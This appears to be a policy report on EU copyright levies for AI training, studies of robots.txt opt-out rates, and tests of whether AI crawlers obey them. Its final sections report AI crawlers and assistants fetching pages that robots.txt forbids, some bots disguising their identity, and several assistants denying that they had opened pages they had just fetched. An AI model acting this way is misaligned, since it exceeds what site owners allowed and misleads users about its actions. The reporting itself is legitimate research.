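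Researchers would owe nothing, and neither would a developer that releases a model under an open-source licence. Payment would be due when somebody sells access to that model. If a university published a model's weights and a hosting company charged customers to use them, the hosting company would pay.

The base for a levy can be hard to define. OpenAI sells access to its models by the token, which gives a clear figure. But a search engine that builds its own model into its results doesn't sell access to it, so the law would have to treat it as if it did and choose a unit for measuring use. Open Future lists the choice of unit among the questions still to settle, along with where to draw the line for open models.

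Creators would hold a claim to payment that they could not waive, and only collecting societies could collect it. EU law already gives authors and performers a claim of this kind when they transfer the right to rent out their films or recordings. The claim would protect people with weak contracts. A freelance journalist who signed over his copyright can't stop his newspaper from licensing the article, but he would still be owed this payment. Open Future would also reserve part of the fund for authors and performers, so that publishers and labels couldn't take all of it.

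Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders. A fixed share would go to what Open Future calls the stewards of publicly available content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future developed the idea from *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), which was more concerned with sustaining the whole supply of public information than with individual creators' rights. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice let Austria send half of its levy on blank media to social and cultural institutions, provided that these served the people entitled to the money. This is only a partial precedent, because a project like Wikipedia serves everyone.

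Mistral, the French AI developer, had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, among others, but says the proposal is its own. A European developer might want a levy on its own industry because training in Europe leaves it more exposed to Article 4 than rivals that train in Texas. A levy on sales would charge them all the same percentage and remove the legal risk.

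In October 2026 Creative Commons backed, in a single line, a levy that would go into a general fund for the open information ecosystem, with "no remuneration right". Nobody could claim a share because a developer had used their work, and whoever ran the fund would decide what to support. Creative Commons would also keep the Article 4 opt-out, with an agreed standard and an EU register.

If the payment is a copyright claim, a good part of a European fund would probably belong to American authors, publishers and studios, because the Berne Convention generally requires a country to treat foreign authors as it treats its own. If nobody had a legal claim on the fund, its money could be spent on European libraries and newsrooms. But a charge that doesn't pay for a right looks a lot like a tax, and EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, whereas copyright laws need only a qualified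 majority. Open Future's plan uses copyright and market-access law, so it is probably easier to pass, but the money would probably be harder to keep within Europe.

### Germany's payment for output

The German government proposed charging for what an AI system produces in its reply to the Commission's copyright consultation, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November 2026. The government had not published the reply a day later (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*), so the details come from dpa and from a speech by the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, on 9 November.

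Hubig argued that the payment should depend on where the AI generates content, whether or not a work is recognisable in the output. EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the developer trained its model. She pointed to GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, in which the Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. A rule that covers only training would miss companies that train outside the EU.

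AI providers would pay for generating content that competes with human work. According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, this would include Suno, Udio and Google's music generator, Lyria. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free. Rightsholders who object would continue to negotiate their own licences, as Warner Music and Universal Music already have.

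The plan is close to an extended collective licence, since an owner who does nothing gets paid and an owner who objects can leave. A songwriter with no prospect of a deal loses nothing by staying in, but a major label would probably do better by leaving. If most of the valuable catalogues left, Suno might pay the labels directly and also pay the levy on output from the same songs, unless the law reduced the levy to match. The published details do not settle whether it would.

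It is also unclear which AI outputs compete with human work. Advertising text and generated pictures obviously might, but Cornelißen asks whether computer code and lists of software tests do. He also expects providers to pass the charge on in their prices. The government has warned that new rules could make the underlying models more expensive or less available in Europe.

The collecting societies promoted the idea early, and they would deduct their running costs from the new income. In November 2025 Robert Staats, a director of the German writers' society VG Wort, gave a personal opinion outlining a payment for output. GEMA (2026) told a Bundestag committee in February that the law should cover both training and output. None of this counts against the plan, but societies that would administer the money are not neutral judges of it.

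### Support from governments and parliaments

*GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, culture ministers from Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands, Spain and ten other EU countries asked the Commission to propose legislation on copyright and AI as soon as possible. Three days earlier, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) had counted eleven countries behind the call. The ministers want fair payment for rightsholders but did not commit to a levy. The Commission's work programme schedules a package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, and Cornelißen thinks it an open question whether the package will include the German idea.

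The European Parliament is a larger obstacle. In a March 2026 resolution, it followed its legal affairs committee's report (European Parliament, 2026) in rejecting a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat-rate payment. It wanted a functioning licensing market that restores rightsholders' bargaining power (Council of the EU, 2026). Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) reports that it also called for a European register of every copyright work used in training, with a record of whether the artist had opted out. The German plan might fit Parliament's position because it keeps the opt-out, but Open Future's plan would need Parliament to change its position.

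Switzerland is planning a bill that would combine clear exclusive rights, extended collective licences and more transparency, and create a claim to payment from foreign AI providers. Lena Leuenberger of the federal intellectual property institute described the bill in an October talk, summarised in Steiger's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). The work is at an early stage, and public consultation could begin in spring 2027. The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* goes further, proposing to make a compulsory licence a condition of entering the UK market, together with disclosure of training data, audits and a trust.

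An Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommended on 24 November that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Recommendation 31). Karnika Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted both to strengthen copyright and to attract AI investors. The government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. If the law follows the recommendation's wording, a developer could avoid it by training in another country. Hubig and Open Future designed their schemes to prevent this.

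### The Berne Convention

The Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copies of their works, and a member country can override that right only where the treaty allows. Two articles expressly allow compulsory licences, provided the author still receives equitable payment. Article 11bis(2) covers broadcasting, and Article 13 covers recording a song that the songwriter has already allowed someone to record. The best-known example of the second kind is the American mechanical licence, which dates from 1909. Neither article covers AI training, so a compulsory licence for training has to pass the three-step test in Article 9(2).

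Payment helps with only part of that test. Delegates added the test to the treaty at a conference in Stockholm in 1967, and the drafting committee used photocopying to explain it. The committee thought that making a very large number of copies would conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and it did not suggest that paying the author would fix this. It thought that making a rather large number for use in industrial firms might not harm the author unreasonably if the law required equitable payment. A royalty can therefore prevent unreasonable harm, but a scheme that takes over an owner's normal business fails the test even if it pays royalties.

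The argument then depends on whether selling training licences is a normal way to exploit a work. For a large news archive, it probably is by now. That is much harder to claim for the drawings of an illustrator who has never had an offer, and defenders of compulsory licences say that nearly every owner in a training set is in the illustrator's position. They can also cite Advocate General Szpunar, who thought that even unpaid training under Article 4 passes the test. Paid training ought to pass more easily. But the usual defence of Article 4 is that owners can withdraw their works, and a compulsory licence removes that option.

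India's plan is therefore the most open of the four to challenge under the treaty. It covers everything a developer can lawfully access and allows no refusal, so it seems to include subscription archives whose owners already sell licences. Open Future avoids most of the conflict by excluding paywalled content. The German plan keeps the owner's right to object and adds a payment, so it is hard to challenge under the treaty. Martin Senftleben, who warned against using the three-step test to restore a veto, similarly argues in *Win-Win* for removing copyright obstacles to training while ensuring that authors get paid.

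India's registration rule is also hard to reconcile with the treaty's ban on formalities. The department can answer that any collecting society has to know whom to pay. That is a good reason to pay unregistered authors late, but a poor reason to deny them the money altogether.

A country that broke these rules would not necessarily be forced to change its law. The three-step test is also part of the World Trade Organization's rules. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American exemption for bars and restaurants playing broadcast music failed the test, but the United States left the exemption in its statute. Developers may care more that a compulsory licence is valid only in the country that grants it. A company that paid the Indian royalty could still be sued in Munich or New York over the same model.

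### Losing the right to refuse

Most organised creators do not want to give up the right to refuse in exchange for a fee. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, told the Bundestag that training should require consent in advance. It argues that the property clause of the German constitution includes the power to decide whether anyone may use or change a work. It also wants payment for output, in addition to consent. India's content industry similarly asked for voluntary licences only. Karnika Bansal notes the conflict in Australia, where a law firm began investigating a class action against AI developers four days before the committee reported. A payment scheme would let training go ahead for a fee, while the claimants would argue that it should not have happened without consent.

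Supporters of levies reply that the present right to refuse is worth less than it appears, because it does not affect models already trained and usually misses copies on other people's websites. Wolters Kluwer's article on GPT-NL concedes that replacing an exclusive right with a claim to payment sounds like the bigger sacrifice. In practice, it may not be for an illustrator whose objections nobody reads.

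Open Future also says that owners would keep control, because they could put their work behind a paywall or a login. A newspaper with subscribers can do that easily, but an illustrator can't, because she publishes her portfolio so that clients can find it. A login also doesn't protect a picture that somebody else has copied onto an open page. A fingerprint register might one day have attached the owner's reservation of rights to such copies, but under the plan the owner would have lost that reservation. The plan could also push more writing behind paywalls, which would conflict with Open Future's work for open access to information.

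Open Future's plan doesn't cover live answers, so a publisher could still charge an assistant for fetching its pages or refuse it access.

### Setting a price without a market

A public body setting a compulsory fee often looks at what willing buyers pay. There is little useful evidence of this for AI training, because the published deals mostly involve very large archives and the fees often cover more than permission to train.

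The existing tariffs give little guidance either. Nobody has shown that a large developer would agree to GEMA's 30 per cent. On a hypothetical base of €5 billion, a 30 per cent rate would raise €1.5 billion and a 1 per cent rate €50 million. An official choosing between them would have no evidence of what a fair bargain would be, and developers would have a lot of money to spend on lobbying. The Indian plan at least allows courts to review the rate, but judges would lack the same evidence.

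Supporters can answer that the alternative isn't a proper market price, since today's fees partly reflect developers' fear of losing in court and most owners get none. A rate that proves too low can be raised at the next review. Under Open Future's version, owners of paywalled content would still sell licences alongside the levy. Officials could compare the levy rate with those prices, although paywalled archives are probably worth more per page than the open web.

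In its May 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office advised that government intervention would be premature and that licensing markets should go on developing. Where a gap in the market seemed unlikely to close, it suggested considering extended collective licences before any stronger measure. Many who wrote to the Office opposed a compulsory licence, and there is a sound economic reason to worry about introducing one early. Once any developer can use a work at the official rate, no developer will pay more than that for permission, so voluntary deals above the rate stop. An early mistake in the rate would then be hard to detect, because there would be no market price to compare it with.

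Eighteen months later the evidence is mixed. Yahoo has signed a collective licence for live answers, record companies have settled with Suno and Udio, and the Third Circuit has described the market for licensing training text as developing rapidly. These developments suggest the Office was right to wait. But they concern large owners or the logging of live searches, and the Office's advice depended on the market spreading to everyone else. The market has hardly begun to reach individual illustrators, translators and freelance journalists, and the case for a levy on their behalf is stronger now than it was in May 2025.

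## Who sets opt-out signals

A compulsory licence would take away creators' right to refuse AI training, and how much they would lose depends partly on how many of them use that right now. EU law treats an opt-out signal as the rightsholder's own decision, but most website owners never write a robots.txt file. The company that runs their shop software or web hosting writes one for them, and it may include a refusal they never asked for or omit one they would have wanted.

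Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, traced opt-outs to whoever wrote them. In October 2026, Lawenda tried every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded, and 3,445,751 sites answered. A site counted as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site or refused training in a Content Signals line. Lawenda then compared each file with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use, and looked for identical files on two or more sites, which suggest a plugin or a copied list. The remaining files counted as individual files.

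Of the sites, 45,837 (1.3 per cent) opt out, with rates ranging from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults, which stay in the file unless the owner changes them, set 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71 per cent on the Slovak list and between 15 and 20 per cent on the other three. In Germany, 58 per cent of opt-outs came from individual files, but that overstates how many the owners wrote themselves, because software appears to have generated 43 per cent of the individual files across the study. After Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own name and blank lines, only 0.23 to 0.44 per cent of sites had a refusal that matched no other site's. This underestimates deliberate refusals, because someone who copies a ready-made list has also made a decision.

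### One company's default

Shoptet runs a platform for online shops, mostly Czech and Slovak ones. In late summer 2026, a Content Signals line that allows search and refuses AI training appeared in its shops' robots.txt files. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that 23 had gained the line between early August and mid-September. Shop owners can allow, refuse or leave unset each of the three uses that Content Signals covers. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, Shoptet had already selected "allow" for search and "disallow" for training. Among Shoptet's Czech shops, 60.3 per cent carry the line, about 1 per cent carry a line that permits everything, and the rest have none.

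That setting accounts for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs on the list and 70 per cent of the Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would be 0.84 per cent and the Slovak rate 0.88 per cent, close to Germany's. The Czech rate probably more than quadrupled within weeks, although hardly any shopkeeper had to do anything. The law seems to have mattered much less. Czech law requires machine-readable means for works online and Slovak law prescribes no form at all, yet the two countries' figures are similar because their shops share a platform.

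Few of these shopkeepers are refusing the use of their own creative work. A shop's pages are mostly product descriptions and photographs, which often belong to a manufacturer or photographer. Shops elsewhere seldom refuse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 4.0 per cent of the shopping sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. The figure was 34.2 per cent in a separate set of 3,668 news outlets.

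Defaults have the same effect on other platforms. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, refuses AI crawlers unless the merchant lets them in, and 95.2 per cent of its 2,558 shops on the list still refuse them. On Squarespace, a website builder, owners have to turn the refusal on, and 0.19 per cent of live sites have done so. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt that refuses AI training, and between 0.32 and 2.09 per cent of the sites on its network use it, depending on the country. Refusal rates are therefore 60 to 95 per cent on platforms that refuse by default, compared with at most 2.1 per cent where owners have to opt out themselves.

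Lawenda considers it legally open whether a preselected setting counts as a reservation of rights. Article 4(3) requires an express reservation, and a developer could argue that a shop owner who never saw the setting has not made one. The owner could reply that the platform acts on the owner's behalf. In Kneschke v. LAION, the Hamburg appeal court attributed a picture agency's reservation to the photographer. But the agency had a contract to license his photographs, while a shop platform only stores its customers' pictures.

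An entry in robots.txt can also opt material out against the owner's wishes. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, told an IETF mailing list in July 2025 that technical staff often add an exclusion to solve a temporary problem and never remove it. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, he described a deputy librarian of Congress who tried and failed to get one removed from a collection of public-domain material on the library's own website.

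### Refusals that the lists miss

Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely enter its archive, so a list of sites taken from the archive will miss many opt-outs. Lawenda could measure the gap in Slovakia because the Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains. A random sample of 10,000 produced 7,787 working sites, of which 4.30 per cent opted out. The rate was 2.94 per cent among sites on Common Crawl's list and 4.78 per cent among the rest, and nearly all of the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. Using the list alone would have understated the Slovak opt-out rate by about a third.

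In the random sample, defaults set 30 per cent of the opt-outs, compared with 71 per cent on the Slovak list, and individual files made up 47 per cent. The finding that one company produced about three quarters of the opt-outs therefore holds only for the sites that Common Crawl records. Shoptet's share of all Slovak opt-outs is probably under a third. The Czech registry does not publish its domains, so nobody can make the same correction there.

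The 2.1 per cent figure for settings that owners switch on is probably too low for the same reason. Cloudflare's ready-made file blocks Common Crawl, and 46 of the 47 Slovak sites in the sample that use it were missing from the list. Those 47 are 0.6 per cent of the working sites. If, hypothetically, Cloudflare served a tenth of Slovak sites, 6 per cent of its Slovak customers would have switched the refusal on. That is several times the measured rate, but still far below the rate when refusal is the default.

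### Publishers and popular sites

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of opt-outs. It used archived copies to track the robots.txt files of 14,000 domains, drawn from three text collections that developers use for training, up to April 2024. In the middle of 2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the collections came from sites that completely blocked an AI developer or a web archive. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent, and 20 to 33 per cent among the largest sources. Like Lawenda's lists, these collections derive from Common Crawl, but from crawls that ended in 2023, before most sites began to block it, so they probably miss fewer refusals.

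The audit also found that about 4.5 per cent of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own, but did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Among sites that blocked at least one of the audited organisations, 91.5 per cent blocked OpenAI and only 52.2 per cent blocked Meta. Most of the owners who did not block Meta had probably not heard of its crawler.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2 to 4 per cent of the text would become off limits by April 2025. The trend since has been more mixed. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, followed 40,455 consistently popular sites and found that refusals among the very largest sites had levelled off by October 2024. By then 484 sites had removed their blocks on GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licences with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. Liu and colleagues also estimated that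 the software used in the earlier audit misread about 10 per cent of robots.txt files. Its makers have since corrected the fault.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites doing so reached only 9 per cent, and popularity alone did not explain the gap. The share of reputable sites blocking GPTBot hardly changed in the last year of that period, so the later growth came mostly from publishers blocking more crawlers.

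These publishers, not their journalists, choose which AI crawlers to admit. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt, 26 news sites went from partly blocking it to blocking it completely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal admit OpenAI, which has licences with both, and refuse other developers by name.

Sites with less content to sell mostly don't mention AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers the robots.txt files of 569 software and finance startups, 82.1 per cent of which named no AI crawler. The researchers sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, covered about four million domains and found that robots.txt is still the main way to give or refuse permission, while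 ai.txt is only starting to spread, mainly on technology sites.

| Study | Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 2,000 largest sources of training text | April 2024 | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Random sample from the same collections | April 2024 | 3.4% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | May 2025 | 60.0% |
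| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Thousand most visited sites | September 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot only) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited sites | September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot only) |
| Mehri and colleagues | Startups | October 2026 | 3.2% |
| Lawenda | Common Crawl's lists for five countries | October 2026 | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| Lawenda | Random Slovak domains | October 2026 | 4.30% |

The share of sites that opt out ranges from under 1 per cent to 60 per cent across the studies. Slight differences in how they count refusals can't explain so wide a range, and site popularity explains much more of it. In each of Lawenda's five countries, sites on a standard popularity ranking opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Hardly any of the difference comes from sites lacking a robots.txt file. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found a robots.txt with at least one instruction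 on 94 per cent of 12 million sites, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the file on only 55.6 per cent of the top million.

All of these counts also miss refusals that people express elsewhere. Lee, Hong and colleagues studied a collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned images in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025). They estimated that 122 million of the entries carry a copyright notice and that 9 to 13 per cent of the images carry a watermark. In the part they examined, 60 per cent of the images from the 50 most common hosts came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. A copyright notice claims ownership but doesn't mention training, so these numbers can't simply go in the table. But the collection links to the server that stores each picture, not to the page where it appeared, and that server often belongs to a platform such as Pinterest. A developer that checks robots.txt on such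 a server learns only what the platform wants.

### What artists know and can change

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, two thirds of whom call themselves professional. Of these, 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Nearly all of those understood it after reading a short explanation, and 75 per cent of them said they were likely to use it. Of the artists who already knew about the file, 38 had their own website. Twenty-seven of them had never used robots.txt, most often because they did not know how, and nine had no control over what the file contained.

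The researchers recruited artists through their own networks and asked them to pass the survey on, which probably attracted people who were already worried about AI. Most had acted against it, for instance by treating their pictures with Glaze, a program that makes an artist's style harder for a model to imitate. A survey of all illustrators might find less worry, but probably not more knowledge of robots.txt, since the most worried artists have the most reason to learn about it.

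Knowing about robots.txt would not have helped most of the artists much. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 websites of members of two American artists' organisations. More than three quarters use one of eight hosting services. The researchers opened an account with each service, and only the paid version of Wix let them edit robots.txt. None of the artists using that version had edited the file, and the researchers found the controls confusing. ArtStation, which hosts about a fifth of the sites, gave artists no choice about crawlers. Carbonmade, a much smaller service, blocked GPTBot and Common Crawl for all its customers. Squarespace had a single switch for blocking AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists, or 17 per cent, had turned it on.

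### Indifference or inability

If most site owners don't mind AI training, low opt-out rates reflect their wishes fairly, and a law that presumes consent does them little harm. But if they mind and can't object, or don't know that they can, lawmakers can learn almost nothing about consent from those rates.

There is good evidence that many site owners don't mind AI crawlers. A startup's website exists to attract attention, and some sites explicitly allow the crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new file of terms for AI agents, cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and also the one they most often allow by name. Some small sites may also accept training because they fear that refusing would make them harder to find in search engines, though refusing GPTBot doesn't have that effect.

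Artists and other site owners on Squarespace have the same opt-out switch, which allows a rough comparison. Seventeen per cent of American artists used it, against 0.19 per cent of owners of all kinds on Lawenda's lists. The dates and countries differ, and if the switch also blocks Common Crawl, the lists will have missed many of the sites that use it. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most ordinary owners have little interest in refusing. Artists are clearly interested, but 17 per cent is far below the 75 per cent who said they would probably use robots.txt once they understood it. Ignorance and awkward tools probably account for most of that shortfall, since many of the artists who knew about the file did not know how to use it, but some of it may arise because people overstate what they will do.

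Lawenda suggests asking owners on hosted platforms whether they know about the setting that controls their site's opt-out signal. Adding an experiment to the survey would better show whether owners are indifferent or lack the knowledge or means to choose. Researchers could draw domains at random from a full registry and ask each owner whether the site now refuses AI training, whether the owner wants it to, and who made the works on it. They could then explain the setting to a random half of the owners, offer to change it for them in either direction, and read everyone's robots.txt again a month later. If owners are indifferent, both halves will change their files at about the same rate. If they lacked knowledge or means, the half that got help will change its files far more often, and some of Shoptet's shopkeepers may well switch the refusal off.

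A sample of domains would leave out creators who have no site. To include them, researchers would have to ask the same questions of a random sample of writers, illustrators and musicians, perhaps through their collecting societies, and add a question about whether the people who publish their work online would pass on a refusal if asked.

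## Whether crawlers obey opt-out signals

A site owner who has opted out still depends on crawler operators to comply. Under the internet standard for robots.txt, which Mehri and colleagues cite, the rules in the file "are not a form of access authorization". There is fairly good evidence that the training crawlers of a few large companies obey these rules, but little evidence about other training crawlers. User-triggered fetchers have a worse record and account for much of the disobedience in news reports.

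### How researchers test a crawler

The basic test of whether a crawler obeys robots.txt uses a website and its server log. A researcher publishes some pages, edits robots.txt to bar the crawler from some or all of them, and gives it time to read the new version. The log records each request's time, the page requested, the network address it came from and the name the visitor gave. A crawler that reads the file has obeyed it only if it then fetches nothing but permitted pages. A crawler that never requests the file can hardly be following it, unless its operator got the rules some other way.

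The researcher also needs permitted pages for comparison, because a crawler that fetches no forbidden pages may not be crawling the site at all. Suppose a crawler fetches 400 of 500 permitted pages and 8 of 500 forbidden ones. It has broken the rules, but it probably fetched 98 per cent fewer forbidden pages than it would have without them. A study would record this as a failure if it counted sites with any violation, but as near-perfect compliance if it counted pages.

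Crawlers' names are the weakest part of the evidence, since operators choose them. If a stranger's program calls itself GPTBot, anyone who identifies crawlers by name will attribute its visits to OpenAI. Researchers can check the network address against the list that the real operator publishes, but Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI and Common Crawl published such lists for their crawlers while Anthropic and ByteDance did not. It is harder to correct for operators that evade blocks by not identifying their crawlers, since logs usually count those visits as human. Most figures on obedience therefore cover only the crawlers that give a name, which probably makes the industry look more compliant than it is.

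TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for blocking bots and charging them for access, found that training crawlers visit in bursts. According to its *State of the Bots* (2025), GPTBot was especially active from late May to the end of June 2025, probably to collect data for a particular model. A month-long test on a few new websites could easily miss such a burst.

### Training crawlers

A 2025 experiment followed 130 self-declared bots on university websites for 40 days. The researchers tried three versions of robots.txt and found that bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter, for instance when the file barred them from certain pages. That is a bad sign for opt-outs, because owners who refuse AI training usually bar the crawler from the whole site. The researchers also traced some of the apparent disobedience to bots posing as other crawlers.

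Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation, which helps sites rank higher in search results, obeyed opt-out signals most. Search engines' own crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI data scrapers and AI assistants came in between. These are averages for whole groups, so an individual crawler such as GPTBot may behave differently.

Liu and colleagues tested 24 crawlers by name on websites they had set up, and could report how eight of them behaved. Seven obeyed, including the crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. Thirteen others never visited, including those of the AI company Cohere and the research institute Ai2.

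The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl match what the operators say they do. But Liu and colleagues had these results by November 2024, and most later measurements cover fetchers or group all AI bots together. A newspaper that tells GPTBot and ClaudeBot not to crawl its site today has good reason to expect them to comply, though the direct evidence is two years old and comes from a small number of test sites.

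The remaining three names on the list are not crawlers. One is Google-Extended, which sites use to opt out of Gemini training. Googlebot fetches the page for search either way, so the server log looks the same whether or not Google honours the opt-out. Apple's Applebot-Extended works the same way. Tests of the kind described above cannot show whether companies honour these opt-outs.

OpenAI's promise not to train on pages fetched for search is equally hard to check. A site can block GPTBot, which collects training data, and admit OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI still receives the pages, and Liu and colleagues point out that a site owner can neither enforce nor verify such a promise. If a site admits both crawlers, OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes (PPC Land). In an early version of their study, Liu and colleagues saw Meta use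 the same crawler names to collect training data and to answer users' questions, so a site owner could not block one use and allow the other.

### User-triggered fetchers

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a bot visits a page in response to a user's question. OpenAI once said in its documentation that its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the file. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed this statement in December 2025. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user starts the request. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file for the same reason. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file, including Claude-User.

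The case for exempting fetchers is that an assistant opening one page for one person does much the same job as a browser, which doesn't consult robots.txt when somebody clicks a link. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the comparison in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, all answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another, which a browser doesn't do. Liu and colleagues note that fetched text can also end up in training data if a company trains on its users' conversations.

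Tests of ChatGPT's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, have produced conflicting results. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages that robots.txt disallowed, both read the file and did not open the pages, although ChatGPT-User also visited once without reading the file. They also tested 23 third-party crawlers that supply AI assistants, and 20 never requested robots.txt.

More recently, the trade site Search Engine World gave 12 assistants two secret web addresses each, one permitted by robots.txt and one forbidden, and checked the server log to see which they fetched (*Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*). Nine fetched the forbidden page, including Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant, while ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not. The test was a single round on one site, so an assistant whose request failed would have appeared to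 comply. Several assistants denied opening pages they had just fetched, so asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to check.

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to software developers. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. They never saw ChatGPT-User request the file, and they identified no xAI request for it. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test sites admitted every crawler, so they could not test whether a crawler would ignore a refusal. The conclusion is probably right for xAI, whose fetcher does not identify itself and could not check the file for rules under its own name.

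OpenAI's case is less certain because Search Engine World saw ChatGPT-User skip a forbidden page, but no one has established why. The app may behave differently from the service for developers, or OpenAI may consult a copy of the rules that another of its crawlers collected. Repeating Chen and colleagues' test with a refusal in the file would help settle this.

| Company | Collecting training data: what it says | What tests found | Fetching for users: what it says | What tests found |
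|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot obeys | GPTBot obeyed | The rules may not apply | Conflicting results |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot obeys | ClaudeBot obeyed | Claude-User obeys | It read the file and skipped a forbidden page |
| Google | It respects Google-Extended | Nobody outside Google can test this | Google-Agent generally ignores the file | Gemini fetched a forbidden page |
| Perplexity | Its search crawler obeys | Not tested | Perplexity-User generally ignores the file | It skipped a forbidden page |

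In its one test, Perplexity's fetcher complied with robots.txt more fully than the company promises. In 2024, however, Perplexity's crawler was repeatedly accused of ignoring the file, a case that *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) describes as prominent.

### TollBit's figures

TollBit sees far more traffic than any of these researchers because it analyses visits to its customers' sites. Its data for the first half of 2026 covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit also sells those publishers a paywall for bots, which is easier to sell if robots.txt looks useless. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the company counts.

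On the European sites, about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed (Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*). ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that barred them by name, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites. At the median European site, bots ignored the rules nearly three times as often as at the median North American site.

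TollBit counts every request for a forbidden address as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey. ChatGPT-User's visits therefore count against it, even though OpenAI has said since December 2025 that the rules may not apply to it. The figure of nearly half is a share of sites, so a crawler that took one forbidden page would count the same as one that took thousands. Bytespider is an odd entry in a list of page fetchers, because Liu and colleagues class it as a training crawler. If they are right, its entry is the only part of TollBit's figures that directly concerns training, and it agrees with their own test.

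A low count of violations doesn't prove that a fetcher behaves well, because it can't break a rule on a site that hasn't set one. Only 9 per cent of the European sites bar Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent in North America.

The regional gap is doubtful. TollBit reported in 2025 that European sites received on average 27 per cent fewer AI requests than American ones. A year later it found that the median European site received four times as many AI scrapes as the median North American site. The two comparisons use different measures, and TollBit's customers have probably changed too. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, suggested to Digiday that the mix of publishers might explain the gap. TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin thinks developers may want text in more languages. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome told Digiday that their bot traffic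 data don't show the same gap, although neither was measuring whether crawlers obey opt-out signals.

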